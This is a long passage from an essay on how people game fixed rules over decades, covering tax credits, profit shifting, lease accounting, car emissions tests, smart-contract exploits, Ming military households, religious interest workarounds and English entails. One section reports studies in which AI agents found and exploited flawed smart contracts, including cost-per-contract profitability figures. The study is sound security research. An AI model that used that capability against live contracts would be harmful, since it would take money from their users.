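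In *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings* (2013), Chetty, Friedman and Saez searched American tax records for self-employed parents who reported almost exactly the income that brings the largest refund under the Earned Income Tax Credit. In 1996 such reports were common in only a few places, including parts of Texas and Florida. By 2008 they had spread across much of the country, though rates still varied widely. About 6.5% of people claiming the credit in Chicago reported self-employment income that put them at that level, compared with 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota.

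The economists followed people who moved, because the differences between neighbourhoods might only reflect who lived there. Self-employed people who moved to a neighbourhood where more people reported the best income became more likely to report it themselves, but those who moved the other way did not become less likely to do so. The third premise predicts this asymmetry, since people learned the method from those around them and then kept using it.

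It is also strong evidence that learning can increase the use of a method even when the stakes don't rise. Congress left the credit much the same between 1996 and 2008, apart from inflation adjustments and some modest expansions, so growth in its value can't explain why the practice spread from place to place.

Treating this as evidence about gaming has two problems. First, random tax audits suggest that much of the reporting was false, which makes it evasion rather than gaming. An automatic procedure would still pay these people if it checked only the tax return, but not if it could check their real income. Second, most employees can't do the same thing, because their employers also report their wages.

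The spread of knowledge also served one of the credit's purposes, which was to encourage low-paid parents to work. In neighbourhoods where more people understood the credit, employees who had a first child changed their earnings more to get a larger payment, mostly by earning more. Counting only the people who cheated would therefore exaggerate how much of the credit's effect had disappeared.

### Profits in tax havens

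The rules for taxing multinational companies have lasted much longer. Since the interwar period, most governments have taxed each subsidiary separately, as if it traded with the rest of its group at market prices. A company can game these rules by having a subsidiary in a tax haven own its patents and charge its other subsidiaries high fees to use them. This moves profit to the haven while the staff and customers stay where they were.

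*Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019* (Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that in 1975 multinationals moved about 2% of the profit they made outside their home countries in this way. By 2019 they moved 37%, or nearly a trillion dollars. The resulting tax loss grew from less than 0.1% of the world's corporate tax revenue to about 10%. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre that Zucman directs, later estimated that they moved about a trillion dollars in 2022, or 35% of foreign profits.

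Part of the increase came from the growth of multinationals, whose foreign profits rose from about 4% of all corporate profits to 18%. But that is only about a 4.5-fold rise, while the share of those profits that companies moved to havens grew about 18-fold.

Higher tax rates don't explain the increase either. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman report in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that the global average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, so moving a dollar of profit to a haven with no tax would have saved about half as much in 2018 as in 1985. Some havens became more attractive by cutting their own rates, but companies were moving a much larger share of their profits even though they often saved less on each dollar.

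A better explanation is that shifting profits became easier. A company can move a patent to another country more easily than a factory, and patents and brands became more important over these decades. Governments also lifted controls on moving money, and accounting firms sold the same tax structures to many clients. Only the accounting firms' sales are clearly a case of learning or copying. Governments also changed many details of their tax laws, sometimes in ways that made shifting easier, so the rules were much less fixed than their central principle.

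The share of profits moved to tax havens has been roughly flat since 2015. It might have levelled off on its own, because some profits are hard to move away from the shops or mines that produce them. But governments began a major international effort to limit profit shifting that year, and without it the share might have kept rising.

### Leases just below the line

American accounting offers a case where the important numbers really did stay fixed. In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American companies, issued a standard meant to reveal leases that were purchases in disguise. If an airline leases a plane for nearly all of the plane's life, it has taken on something very like a loan. The standard made a company record a lease as a debt if it met any of these tests:

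- the company would own the asset at the end of the lease;
- the company could buy the asset cheaply at the end;
- the lease lasted for at least 75% of the asset's useful life; or
- the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value in today's money.

Suppose a plane costs $100 million and lasts 25 years. An 18-year lease covers only 72% of its life. If the payments are worth $89 million and the airline has no right to the plane afterwards, the lease counts as an ordinary rental under all four tests, and the airline records no debt. If the payments were worth $90 million, the airline would have to record the whole amount on its balance sheet.

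The board issued many amendments and interpretations but kept the 75% and 90% thresholds until a new standard replaced them for public companies in 2019. In a 2005 report, the staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases that did not appear on their balance sheets.

That figure measures how much the standard left out, but not how much companies gamed it. The total included ordinary leases, such as a shop renting its premises for five years, that don't disguise a purchase. A single estimate also can't show a trend, but Cornaggia, Franzen and Simin (2012) found one in *Managing the Balance Sheet with Operating Leases*. Leases off the balance sheet grew roughly eightfold as a share of total debt between 1980 and 2007, while leases on the balance sheet fell by half. If companies had just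 started leasing more, both kinds should have grown.

Companies may also have preferred shorter leases for other reasons, such as to replace equipment more often. But the thresholds made it easy for advisers to reuse a successful lease structure, since one at 89% one year would still pass the next.

The standard still partly served its purpose, because companies had to list their future lease payments in the notes to their accounts, which credit-rating agencies used to estimate the missing debt. Investors who read only the balance sheet were more likely to be misled. In 2019 the new standard put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet, which made the thresholds much less important.

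### Where gaming stayed low

The NEDC itself is one of the best examples of a rule that people gamed little for years. In the Dutch data, the gap hardly grew between 1998 and 2006, when the test had little effect on carmakers' costs. Carmakers had years to study the procedure and could already have taped over the seams, but they seem to have had too little reason to do much of this until fines and taxes depended on the result.

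The United States has had valuable fuel-economy targets for longer than Europe, but seems to have had less trouble with gaming. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, which reposts a statement from the ICCT, reports that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less in the United States than in Europe. Tietge credits independent tests of vehicles already on the road. That is plausible, since a carmaker can't prepare a car it has already sold for a test, for example by taping over its seams, but the American procedure also differs in other ways that could explain the result.

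Fully electric cars have no exhaust, so they pass the European test without gaming, and their measured tailpipe emissions can't differ from their real ones. Between 2018 and 2023, real emissions from all new cars fell by about 15%, almost entirely because a growing share of them were electric. The test doesn't count emissions from generating electricity, so it could still fail to serve a broader purpose, such as reducing total emissions.

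### Collapse, plateau or steps

Rules rarely seem to lose all their effect, at least over a few decades. Mexico City's driving ban may have had no effect on pollution, but Davis found that the effect was absent from the start and did not fade over time. Europe's emissions limit kept roughly a third of its apparent effect, companies still pay tax on most of their foreign profits where they earn them, and the lease standard kept some debts visible.

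More often, gaming seems to grow over a long period, sometimes with sudden jumps. Gaming of the car test began to grow quickly when governments tied money to the test, and plug-in hybrids later opened a much larger gap. Individual car models moved in steps even when the average rose smoothly. The toy model produces a steady curve instead, because nobody in it invents a new product.

It is harder to tell whether gaming eventually levels off, because people usually replace a rule once its failure becomes obvious. In the German logs, the NEDC gap fell from 37% in 2016 to 30% in 2018. That fall may not mean gaming had peaked, because carmakers were moving to the new test by then and the cars still using the old one may not have been typical. Tietge and colleagues had predicted a gap of 49% by 2020 if the old test stayed. The lease thresholds also disappeared before anyone could see where gaming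 would level off.

These cases probably make gaming look more common than it is, because researchers tend to study rules that people already suspect of failing.

Rising stakes explain when gaming of the car test took off, but they don't fully explain its growth. If carmakers had already known every trick and only needed a reason to use it, the gap might have jumped at once. Instead it grew for several years, so carmakers may have still been learning. But the EU was also phasing in its limit over those years, and carmakers could use some tricks only when they redesigned a model. The data don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

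The tax credit is better evidence of learning, because the method spread while its reward hardly changed. Profit shifting also grew while the saving on each dollar shifted often fell, but cheaper methods probably contributed as much as knowledge did. Methods can accumulate, as the third premise says, but less automatically than it implies, because a method may go unused for years until the reward rises or the cost falls.

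A permanent rule can't become stricter, which removes one cause of Europe's trouble, but the other causes remain. Gaming a fixed tax on foreign profits becomes more worthwhile as companies grow, and a fixed limit on car emissions may become harder to meet honestly if buyers start to want heavier cars. A rule that people didn't game in its first ten years could still quickly become less effective in its twentieth year.

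## Blockchain contracts as rules that nobody can amend

Governments could have amended the car test, the tax credit and the lease standard, so those cases can't test the argument's fourth premise, that nobody can close the gaps in a fixed rule. Some computer programs come closer to being rules that nobody can amend. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold money and pay it to anyone who meets its conditions. No official approves the payment, and the computers run the code exactly as its author wrote it.

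Once a contract is on the ledger, even its author can't edit the code, so many authors build in another way to make changes. *Mining Characteristics of Vulnerable Smart Contracts Across Lifecycle Stages* (Peng, Li and Li, 2025) describes contracts that forward calls to a second contract, which the author can replace with a newer version. But a thief can steal the power to change a contract. The trading platform Drift lost $285 million in April 2026 after someone took over its administrative authority. The attack is one of 135 incidents in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026). Avoiding this risk is one reason to write a contract that nobody can change.

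Some blockchain users also believe that "code is law", which DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes as the theory that people may do anything the code's logic allows. If that is right, smart contracts can't have loopholes, because they have no purpose beyond what their code does. This argument ignores intention, whereas Lord Hoffmann appealed to Parliament's intention to rule out successful tax avoidance.

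### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. In 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from investors who would vote on which projects to fund. Under its terms, the code took priority over any ordinary-language description of it. That June, somebody used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, out of the fund. *Survey on Quality Assurance of Smart Contracts* (2023) calls this the most notable attack on smart contracts.

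An anonymous open letter soon appeared, supposedly from the person who had taken the ether. It argued that the taker had broken no rule, because the code permitted the withdrawal and the fund's terms made the code decisive. Nobody proved who wrote the letter, but those terms made its argument hard to answer.

A waiting period in the code stopped the taker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In July most of them switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, because they thought a ledger was worth little if people could rewrite it whenever they disliked the result. They kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, and the taker still held the ether recorded on it.

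Ethereum's users overrode The DAO's contract without amending it, by changing the ledger it ran on. The contract's authors could not have done this alone. The fourth premise was therefore true of the contract but not of the community that enforced it. Such changes are rare but still happen. DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, changed its software in a similar way to recover $9 million lost in an attack on the trading service Balancer.

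### Flaws that lasted for years

A fixed contract can seem to work well for years before anyone exploits a flaw in it. In January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ether, worth $26 million, from Truebit, a service that verifies computations. According to DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols*, the 2021 code contained a kind of arithmetic error that developers now routinely check for. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that the error had been there since the launch and that automated programs soon copied the attack.

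Truebit had no public record of an outside audit. Balancer lost $128 million in November 2025 even though the exploited contract, which had been running since 2021, had passed several audits. In December attackers hit three more projects that had launched in 2020 or 2021. DL News points out that programmers at that time knew less about dangerous flaws. Programmers have since learned a lot, but they can only use that knowledge to protect contracts that somebody can still change or replace.

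The security firm CertiK (2026) counted 204 incidents caused by flawed code in the first half of 2026, and a growing share involved contracts more than a year old. The 204 incidents cost about $152 million, or 12% of the losses CertiK recorded. More than 60% of the losses went to attackers who stole access to wallets or tricked people with phishing, which fixing a contract's code does not prevent.

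Copying also spreads flaws, because developers often start from somebody else's code. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes attacks on two projects with closely related code, about seven hours apart on the same day in 2023. The second project had time to learn from the first attack, but a project whose contract nobody can change or pause could only have warned people to take their money out.

A contract can also become unsafe when the system it runs on changes, even if its own code stays the same. Some older contracts relied on a check that distinguished accounts controlled directly by users from accounts run by programs. A later upgrade let user-controlled accounts run programs too, so the check stopped working. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, reports that one contract lost $85,000 as a result.

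A small repair would often have stopped an attack, but nobody could amend the contract. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tried to write an extra check for each of 53 past attacks on Ethereum contracts and succeeded for 28. When they replayed those 28 attacks against the repaired code, the new checks blocked all of them.

They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see whether the checks would have interfered with normal use. About 98% went through unchanged. Some of the rest were earlier attacks, but others were legitimate. One check would have blocked all 88 visits from a program doing scheduled maintenance. Even with hindsight, the researchers sometimes wrote rules that were too strict, and a founder who made such a mistake in a fixed contract could not correct it.

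### AI agents and forgotten contracts

Searching old code for flaws used to make sense only when a contract held a lot of money. In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, measured how well AI agents could find and exploit these flaws. They gave ten models up to an hour on each of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, using simulated copies of the blockchains. Together the models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money.

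The models' training data might have described some of these attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that were attacked after that data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value.

A further test covered 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so it barely made a profit. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

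At these prices, finding one vulnerable contract cost about $1,738, so searching was profitable only if the average flaw was worth more. If the cost fell to a tenth of that, an average of $200 would be enough. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that attackers already search contracts that would yield only a few hundred dollars. Several security experts told DL News that AI has made neglected contracts much more attractive targets, though it is hard to prove that a particular attacker used AI. Some suspect that AI found the Truebit flaw, but nobody has confirmed it.

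OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a similar test, based on 117 serious flaws from 40 professional audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% at exploiting them, compared with 33% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. AI companies have since released stronger models.

Agents were worse at finding every flaw in a contract and at repairing flaws without breaking anything else. Some stopped looking after finding one. An attacker needs only one flaw, but the author of a contract that can't be amended has to find them all before launch. Authors can use the same models, though, and a cheap search before launch could let them remove many of the flaws that attackers would find later.

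Xiao and colleagues also examined 48 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of 2025. The amount taken had almost no correlation with the complexity of a contract's code or the time between its launch and the attack. It rose mainly with the amount the contract held. But all 48 contracts had been attacked, so the result can't be used to tell whether simple contracts are safer or whether risk rises with age.

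### Contracts that have lasted

Some simple contracts have gone unchanged for years while holding very large sums. One of the best known, from 2017, issues a token called wrapped ether. Anyone can deposit one ether to get one token, or return a token to get the ether back. Another contract has collected ether deposits since 2020 from people who help run Ethereum, but it has no function for paying any out.

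Both contracts do very little, and they require neither outside information, such as market prices, nor a judgment about whether a loan is safe. Counting tokens is also nearly the whole purpose of wrapped ether, just as keeping to one side is nearly the whole purpose of the rule of the road. Lending against collateral is harder, because a market price is only a proxy for the collateral's worth. In the study by Bobadilla and colleagues, checks on prices and exchange rates were the most common type of repair, accounting for 8 of the 28 cases.

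These long-lived contracts could still mislead an observer, because people no longer pay attention to the contracts that failed. Suppose that 1,000 contracts each have the same one-in-five chance of being drained every year. After ten years about 107 would still hold their money, and an observer might credit their design rather than luck. Survival is better evidence of good design when a contract has held billions, since many skilled people have had a strong reason to attack it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the most heavily used contracts receive more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit than those in its test.

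Obscurity protects some contracts instead. zkSecurity, a firm that checks cryptographic code, gives the example of systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. These systems looked safe partly because few attackers understood the code well enough to test it, and they usually held less money than simpler targets. The first two known exploits of such systems in live use came in 2026.

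Lists of attacks can't correct for this bias because the lists leave out every contract that nobody attacked, as Gattermayer and colleagues acknowledge. Peng and colleagues started from a random sample of 5,000 contracts and found 800 in which at least two detection programs agreed on a flaw. About a tenth of the largest group of flawed contracts were still in use more than 1,400 days after their first transaction. Peng and colleagues didn't record how much money the contracts held, so some may have survived because they held too little to attract thieves.

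Total losses don't show a steady decline in safety either. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), the security company Immunefi counted more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year, but losses from attacks on decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) were 74% below their 2022 peak. Attackers seem to be finding more flaws without necessarily taking more money.

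### "The code allowed it" in court

Defendants in American criminal courts have had some success arguing that the code allowed what they did. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, an automated lending and trading service. He traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's token, then borrowed against the inflated value. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) objected that Eisenberg "didn’t even lie to the machine".

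Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the convictions in May 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement that mattered. Mango had no terms of service and didn't require borrowers to promise repayment. Mango itself also measured the value of the collateral, so Eisenberg had made no false statements to the platform.

After the ruling, trades that the code allowed could still be unlawful. According to Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025), the judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the market, and prosecutors might be able to charge him for it in another district. In *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale adds that Mango's code could help define what its users expected of each other, but it had no bearing on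 whether Eisenberg's trades on other platforms were lawful.

Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, arguing that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide described what borrowers had to do. They also said that people controlled Mango's software and had intervened after the attack. If so, Mango's rules were less fixed than Eisenberg's defence suggested.

In a later case, the brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from traders on Ethereum. The traders used programs that profit by placing trades ahead of other people's, and the brothers designed a trap for those programs. Their first trial ended in November 2025 when the jury couldn't agree on a verdict.

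At a later hearing, described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether a penalty that Ethereum had automatically imposed on the brothers for one of their steps operated like a rule. Their lawyer said it was only a "disincentive". If he was right, anyone willing to pay the penalty was free to take the step. Prosecutors replied that the software the brothers had tricked was meant partly to prevent what they did, according to its specifications.

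Clarke acquitted both brothers in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), she considered only whether they had broken the laws named in the charges, and concluded that they had not lied. She didn't decide whether their conduct was ethical or broke some other law.

Neither judge adopted "code is law". Both applied a fraud law that requires deception, but people who game an automatic rule often don't need to deceive anyone. They give the procedure accurate information, and it runs as written. To punish such conduct, lawmakers would probably need an offence that doesn't require deception.

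### How far the comparison with law goes

Taking money through a coding error differs from lawful tax avoidance. Truebit's programmers chose a sensible test but made an arithmetic mistake, much as a clerk might misprint a tax rate, and the attacker used it to take other people's money. People who avoid tax usually keep more of their own money by using a law in a way its drafters did not foresee, even though the drafters wrote what they intended.

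Mango is closer to gaming. Its software correctly read the market price, which was meant to reflect the collateral's value, but Eisenberg raised that price without making the collateral more valuable. Counting every loss from flawed code as the use of a loophole would overstate how often people game rules this way.

Smart contracts also fail faster than most laws, and far more suddenly than in the toy model of decline. One attacker can empty a contract within minutes, even if every other user behaves as its author hoped. Stolen money is sometimes frozen or returned, including $115 million in the first half of 2026 according to CertiK, but by then the contract has usually stopped being useful.

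People can also leave a smart contract much more easily than a country. Peng and colleagues found that half of the contracts in their largest flawed group were active for 34 days or less. Truebit's contract had once held almost 44,000 ether, about five times what the attacker took, so most of the money had left before the attack. When users leave an ageing contract, they shrink the reward for attacking it. People under a permanent tax law or constitution can't simply switch to a newer version, so the reward for finding a gap may keep growing as long as the rule lasts.

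## Old laws that could not be repealed

Smart contracts are only about a decade old, but some older rules bound families and whole faiths for centuries. People who disliked these rules had little hope of repealing them, because a dynasty's founder had forbidden changes, the rules were believed to come from God, or the nobles who benefited from them sat in Parliament.

### One soldier per household

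Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368, wanted a large army that would cost the central government little. He relied on military households, families with a permanent, hereditary duty to keep one able-bodied man in the army. Some families had followed Zhu or his defeated rivals during the civil wars. Officials drafted others or registered them as punishment for a crime. *The Art of Being Governed* (Szonyi, 2017) uses genealogies and contracts from China's southeast coast to show how these families handled this duty.

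Under the original policy, a soldier's eldest son replaced him. But some soldiers had several sons and others had none, so the government let each family decide who would go. *Everyday politics in the Ming* (Szonyi, 2018) describes several families' arrangements. The two Zheng brothers reopened their dead father's will. The law required equal shares, but the younger brother took 75% of the estate, and in return he and all his descendants took on the army duty. A generation later, his second son agreed to serve in exchange for priority at the family's ancestral sacrifices.

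The Cai family divided into six branches, one for each son of the first soldier. Each branch supplied a soldier for ten years, so its turn came every 60 years. In 1484 the family lengthened the term to 30 years, which made the cycle 180 years. If the first 30-year term began that year, the branch that served it would not have been due again until 1664, twenty years after the Ming dynasty fell.

Other families paid one man and his descendants to serve for everyone. When the Guo family's soldier died and left only an infant son, his relatives drew lots. The loser's descendants inherited the duty, and the rest of the family gave him what their genealogy calls a reward. The Wang family found a substitute who had been registered as a Buddhist monk. His "descendants" were to adopt the surname Wang and serve permanently, living on the rent from land that a wealthy Wang had donated.

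Families had good reason to pay their soldier generously, because if he deserted, an official might seize any able-bodied relative instead. Their payments therefore helped the government prevent desertion.

Most of this wasn't gaming, because Zhu wanted a soldier and a family that paid a cousin to stay at his post supplied one. The rule's weakness was that a household owed one man whether it had six adult men or two hundred. As families grew, the burden on each man fell even without a clever contract, and the army gained nothing from the extra people.

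Szonyi calls many of the families' strategies regulatory arbitrage, because they exploited differences between two sets of rules, or between a family's official status and its real situation. Military households, for example, received tax waivers in return for their service. *Why Military Institutions Matter for Ming History* (Robinson, 2017) describes households that claimed civilians' farmland as their own, presumably to extend the waiver to it. Influential civilians took over military land for the same benefit. People who owed taxes or had committed crimes also hid in military camps, where the local magistrate's men had trouble reaching them.

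Some of these practices did defeat the system's purpose. About three-quarters of Ming soldiers were supposed to farm so that the army could feed itself. Hasegawa's (2017) review of *The Art of Being Governed* describes how the Hu family joined with two others to form a single military household, which met its obligations by rotation. By the early sixteenth century they were renting their assigned fields to tenants. The government still collected tax on the land, but the soldiers it had put there to farm were living off their tenants' work. There was also simple evasion on the coast, where at least one member of a family of hereditary commanders was a smuggler and pirate.

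Szonyi argues that the households' success in limiting their service reduced the number and quality of soldiers over nearly three centuries. Emperors came to depend on mercenaries, and the expense helped bring the dynasty down. This is plausible, but the family contracts can't be the whole explanation, because many of them were designed to stop soldiers from deserting. The army as a whole also didn't shrink, although it no longer paid for most of its own upkeep. Robinson puts it at 1.2 million soldiers in 1392 and perhaps 2 million in the mid-seventeenth century, when some estimates ran to nearly 4 million.

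It is also unclear whether the families learned from each other, as the argument's third premise requires. Hasegawa points out that they may have worked out similar arrangements separately, or had help from handbooks and legal specialists.

### What the founder's heirs could change

According to *Ming law* (2008), Zhu valued a legal code partly because it would help to maintain permanent institutions centred on his descendants. *From Ming to Qing* (Jiang, 1996) dates the final version of the code, with 460 articles, to 1397. Zhu decreed that it must stay unchanged for the rest of the dynasty. A year later he issued instructions on village life, which Farmer translates in *Zhu Yuanzhang and Early Ming Legislation* (1995). Officials who dared to "confound" them faced death, and commoners who did so faced banishment to the frontier with their whole families.

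His successors made new laws without changing the code. *Precedents and the Dissolution of Marriage Agreements in Ming China (1368–1644)* (2003) describes how officials proposed "precedents", extra rules for problems that the code didn't cover well. Unlike the code, precedents could be revoked. In 1465, officials revoked one about broken marriage agreements, and three years later they issued another.

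The army's rules changed in the same way. The government published a collection of precedents on military administration in 1429 and updated it in 1436 and 1439. Its general collection of 1500 contained 279 decisions, 78 of which concerned military personnel. One reform, the localization policy, effectively freed soldiers' relatives in their home villages from conscription. Szonyi's *The Art of Being Governed* describes four cycles in which people adapted to a changing institution. Robinson, who prefers to see the period as one of adaptation rather than decline, says that officials often changed a policy without acknowledging it.

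The hereditary duty lasted, but much of what surrounded it changed. The Ming households are therefore better evidence of how people live with a permanent obligation than of what happens when nobody can adjust a rule.

The law could change even when its wording did not. The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming, copied most of the old code, including an article on crimes by people whose status entitled them to a special hearing. Jiang notes that the article's text stayed the same, but the official commentary first named different judges and then, in 1740, was removed, which left the emperor free to choose the judges.

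### Lending without a loan

Religious bans on interest come closer to being fixed, because believers who attribute a rule to God can't claim the authority to change it. The Torah forbids Israelites from charging each other interest and from adding to or removing any of its commandments. The Qur'an permits trade but forbids *riba*, which most Muslim jurists understand to include interest on loans. In 1311–12 a church council at Vienne ordered that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin be punished as a heretic.

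In all three religions, people who wanted to lend for profit replaced loans with transactions that their scriptures allowed. A simple Islamic version uses two sales. Suppose Amina needs 100 dinars. Yusuf sells her some cloth for 110 dinars, payable in a year, and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash. Yusuf has his cloth again, and Amina has 100 dinars and owes 110, though neither of them has made a loan.

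Muslim jurists call such devices *hiyal*. By the ninth century, roughly 250 years after Muhammad's death, they were writing whole books of them. The jurists never agreed about the double sale. Those of the Shafi'i school generally accepted it because each sale was valid on its face, while Malikis and Hanbalis rejected it because of what the parties were plainly trying to do.

The Jewish device, the *heter iska*, turns the lender into an investor. It builds on an arrangement in the Talmud that treats money given to a trader as half loan and half investment. Rabbis in Poland had developed a standard contract by around 1600, perhaps two thousand years after the ban. It works like this:

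1. An investor gives a shopkeeper 1,000 coins, and they agree to share the profits and losses on the invested part.
2. The shopkeeper receives a small wage, since working for nothing on the investor's share would itself be a hidden form of interest.
3. If the shopkeeper claims to have lost money, he must produce reliable witnesses. If he claims a low profit, he must swear a solemn oath.
4. He can avoid all this by paying a fixed sum, such as 60 coins, on top of the original 1,000.

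Nearly everyone pays the fixed sum, so the investment looks just like a loan at 6%. Israeli banks now use a general *heter iska* that covers all their business.

Christian merchants used what theologians called the triple contract. The Church let people profit from a partnership but not from a loan, because a partner could lose money, while a lender was owed the full amount whatever happened. Suppose a merchant puts 100 ducats into a partnership and expects to make 12 a year. In a second contract, his partner guarantees the 100 ducats in return for 4 of the expected 12. In a third, the merchant sells his remaining claim to an uncertain 8 ducats for a certain 5. He now gets 5% a year and can't lose his capital. Each contract was lawful on its own, like the two carve-outs that J. Crew combined, but together they removed the risk that had justified the profit.

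The triple contract was in use by the late fifteenth century. In 1515 the theologian Johann Eck defended it in a public debate at Bologna, with support from the Fugger banking family. Pope Sixtus V condemned such arrangements in 1586, but many theologians interpreted his ruling narrowly and went on approving them.

How far these devices defeated the bans depends on what the bans were for. If the purpose was to stop people from earning money on money, the devices defeated it almost completely among merchants and bankers. But the verse in Exodus is about lending to the poor, and the devices fit that kind of loan less well. A *heter iska* needs a business or property to invest in, and rabbis have disagreed about whether someone borrowing to buy food can use one. Many Jewish communities still run funds that lend to needy people without interest.

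The double sale also leaves the borrower some protection. Because Amina owes the price of a purchase, her debt stays at 110 dinars if she pays late, whereas ordinary interest would keep accumulating. The Qur'an condemns *riba* that doubles and redoubles. Yusuf could increase the debt by arranging another double sale when the first debt fell due, but Amina would have to agree.

Sometimes a workaround served a law's purpose better than the law did. The Torah cancels debts every seventh year and warns people not to refuse a poor neighbour a loan because that year is near. According to the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, the sage Hillel saw that people were refusing anyway, so he introduced a document called the *prozbul*. It transferred a lender's loans to a court, which kept them from being cancelled. Borrowers lost their relief in the seventh year, but they could get loans again.

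### The court crier's land

English landowners faced a more worldly obstacle to repeal. An entail was a grant of land to someone "and the heirs of his body", meant to keep an estate in one family. The classic account is *Blackstone's Commentaries*, an 1803 edition of the English judge William Blackstone's work with notes by St. George Tucker, a Virginian judge.

Judges at first treated such a grant as conditional on having a child, so the holder could sell the land once a child was born. Many did so at once and then bought the land back free of restrictions. In 1285 the nobility obtained a statute, *De Donis*, to close this loophole. It required the land to pass to the holder's descendants or, if there were none, to return to the family that had granted it.

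The law protecting entails kept land in families, but it also caused serious trouble. Blackstone lists tenants who lost their leases when a landowner died, creditors who couldn't recover debts from the land, and buyers who learned too late that their land was subject to an old entail. Children could disobey their fathers without fear of disinheritance. A family could also keep its estate after one of its members committed treason, so kings disliked entails and nobles refused to consider repeal.

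Lawyers eventually defeated the statute with a fake lawsuit, the common recovery. University of Nottingham's *Common Recovery* follows one from 1817, in which Sir Thomas Woollaston White wanted to free an entailed estate for sale:

1. White transferred the land to an associate, James Hall.
2. Thomas Ward Denison, who was in on the plan, sued Hall for it. He claimed that a man called Hugh Hunt had wrongfully turned him off the land.
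3. Hall replied that he had got the land from White and called on White to defend the title. White in turn called on one George Humphrys.
4. Humphrys accepted the task. Denison asked to speak with him privately, and they left the courtroom. Only Denison came back.
5. Since Humphrys had abandoned the case, the court awarded the land to Denison. It also ordered Humphrys to compensate White with land of equal value, and White to compensate Hall.

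The court crier, a poor employee with no such land to give, usually played the part of Humphrys. In theory, White's heirs lost nothing because the compensation would replace the entailed estate, but they received none. The Duke of Newcastle eventually bought the land.

Blackstone reckons that this took about two hundred years to arrive. Judges had hinted at the idea in the fourteenth century, and in 1472, in *Taltarum's Case*, they openly accepted it with the encouragement of Edward IV, who wanted traitors' land. Later historians have found recoveries against entails from some decades earlier, so the case probably confirmed an existing practice. According to *Recovery, or Common Recovery*, an old encyclopedia article that draws on Blackstone, churchmen had already devised the method to get around the mortmain statutes, which restricted gifts of land to the Church. The third premise covers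 people copying devices under one rule, but they can evidently also carry them from one rule to another.

Recoveries, the lawsuits landowners used to end entails, became so common that, as Blackstone says, no court would allow anyone to question them. Kane saw a "squatter's right" in the network that splits up bank deposits, and the term fits recoveries too. In 1833 Parliament abolished the lawsuit and let landowners end an entail with a simple deed.

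Entails still had some effect. A landowner could no longer use one to bind his descendants for ever, but he could bind them for a generation or so. Families that broke an entail often created a new one, typically when an eldest son came of age and agreed terms with his father. Parliament also barred the use of recoveries to break entails that the Crown had created, where the land would return to the Crown if the family died out.

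Tucker's notes describe how Virginia stopped landowners from using recoveries, a kind of fake lawsuit, to break entails. In 1710 it declared that only an act of its assembly could break one, so owners asked the assembly for private acts to release particular estates. In 1734 the assembly created a cheaper procedure for land worth up to £200. Virginia abolished entails in 1776, soon after independence. In England, where entails were easy to break, people could create new ones until the 1990s.

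### Pork and leaven

The Jewish and Muslim bans on eating pork have lasted as long as the bans on interest, but people have not developed comparable ways around them. A payment's legal character depends on the agreement behind it, so lenders and borrowers can turn interest into a profit share or the price of some cloth. They cannot change whether a food is pork by making an agreement.

The rules of Passover are a good test of this explanation. During the festival, Jews may not eat or own leavened food, such as bread. Someone who owns whisky can sell it to a non-Jew beforehand and buy it back a week later, without moving a bottle. Israel's chief rabbis do this each year with the state's leaven. The ban on eating applies to the same food, week and people, but it has no equivalent workaround, because a contract can change who owns food but not whether someone has eaten it.

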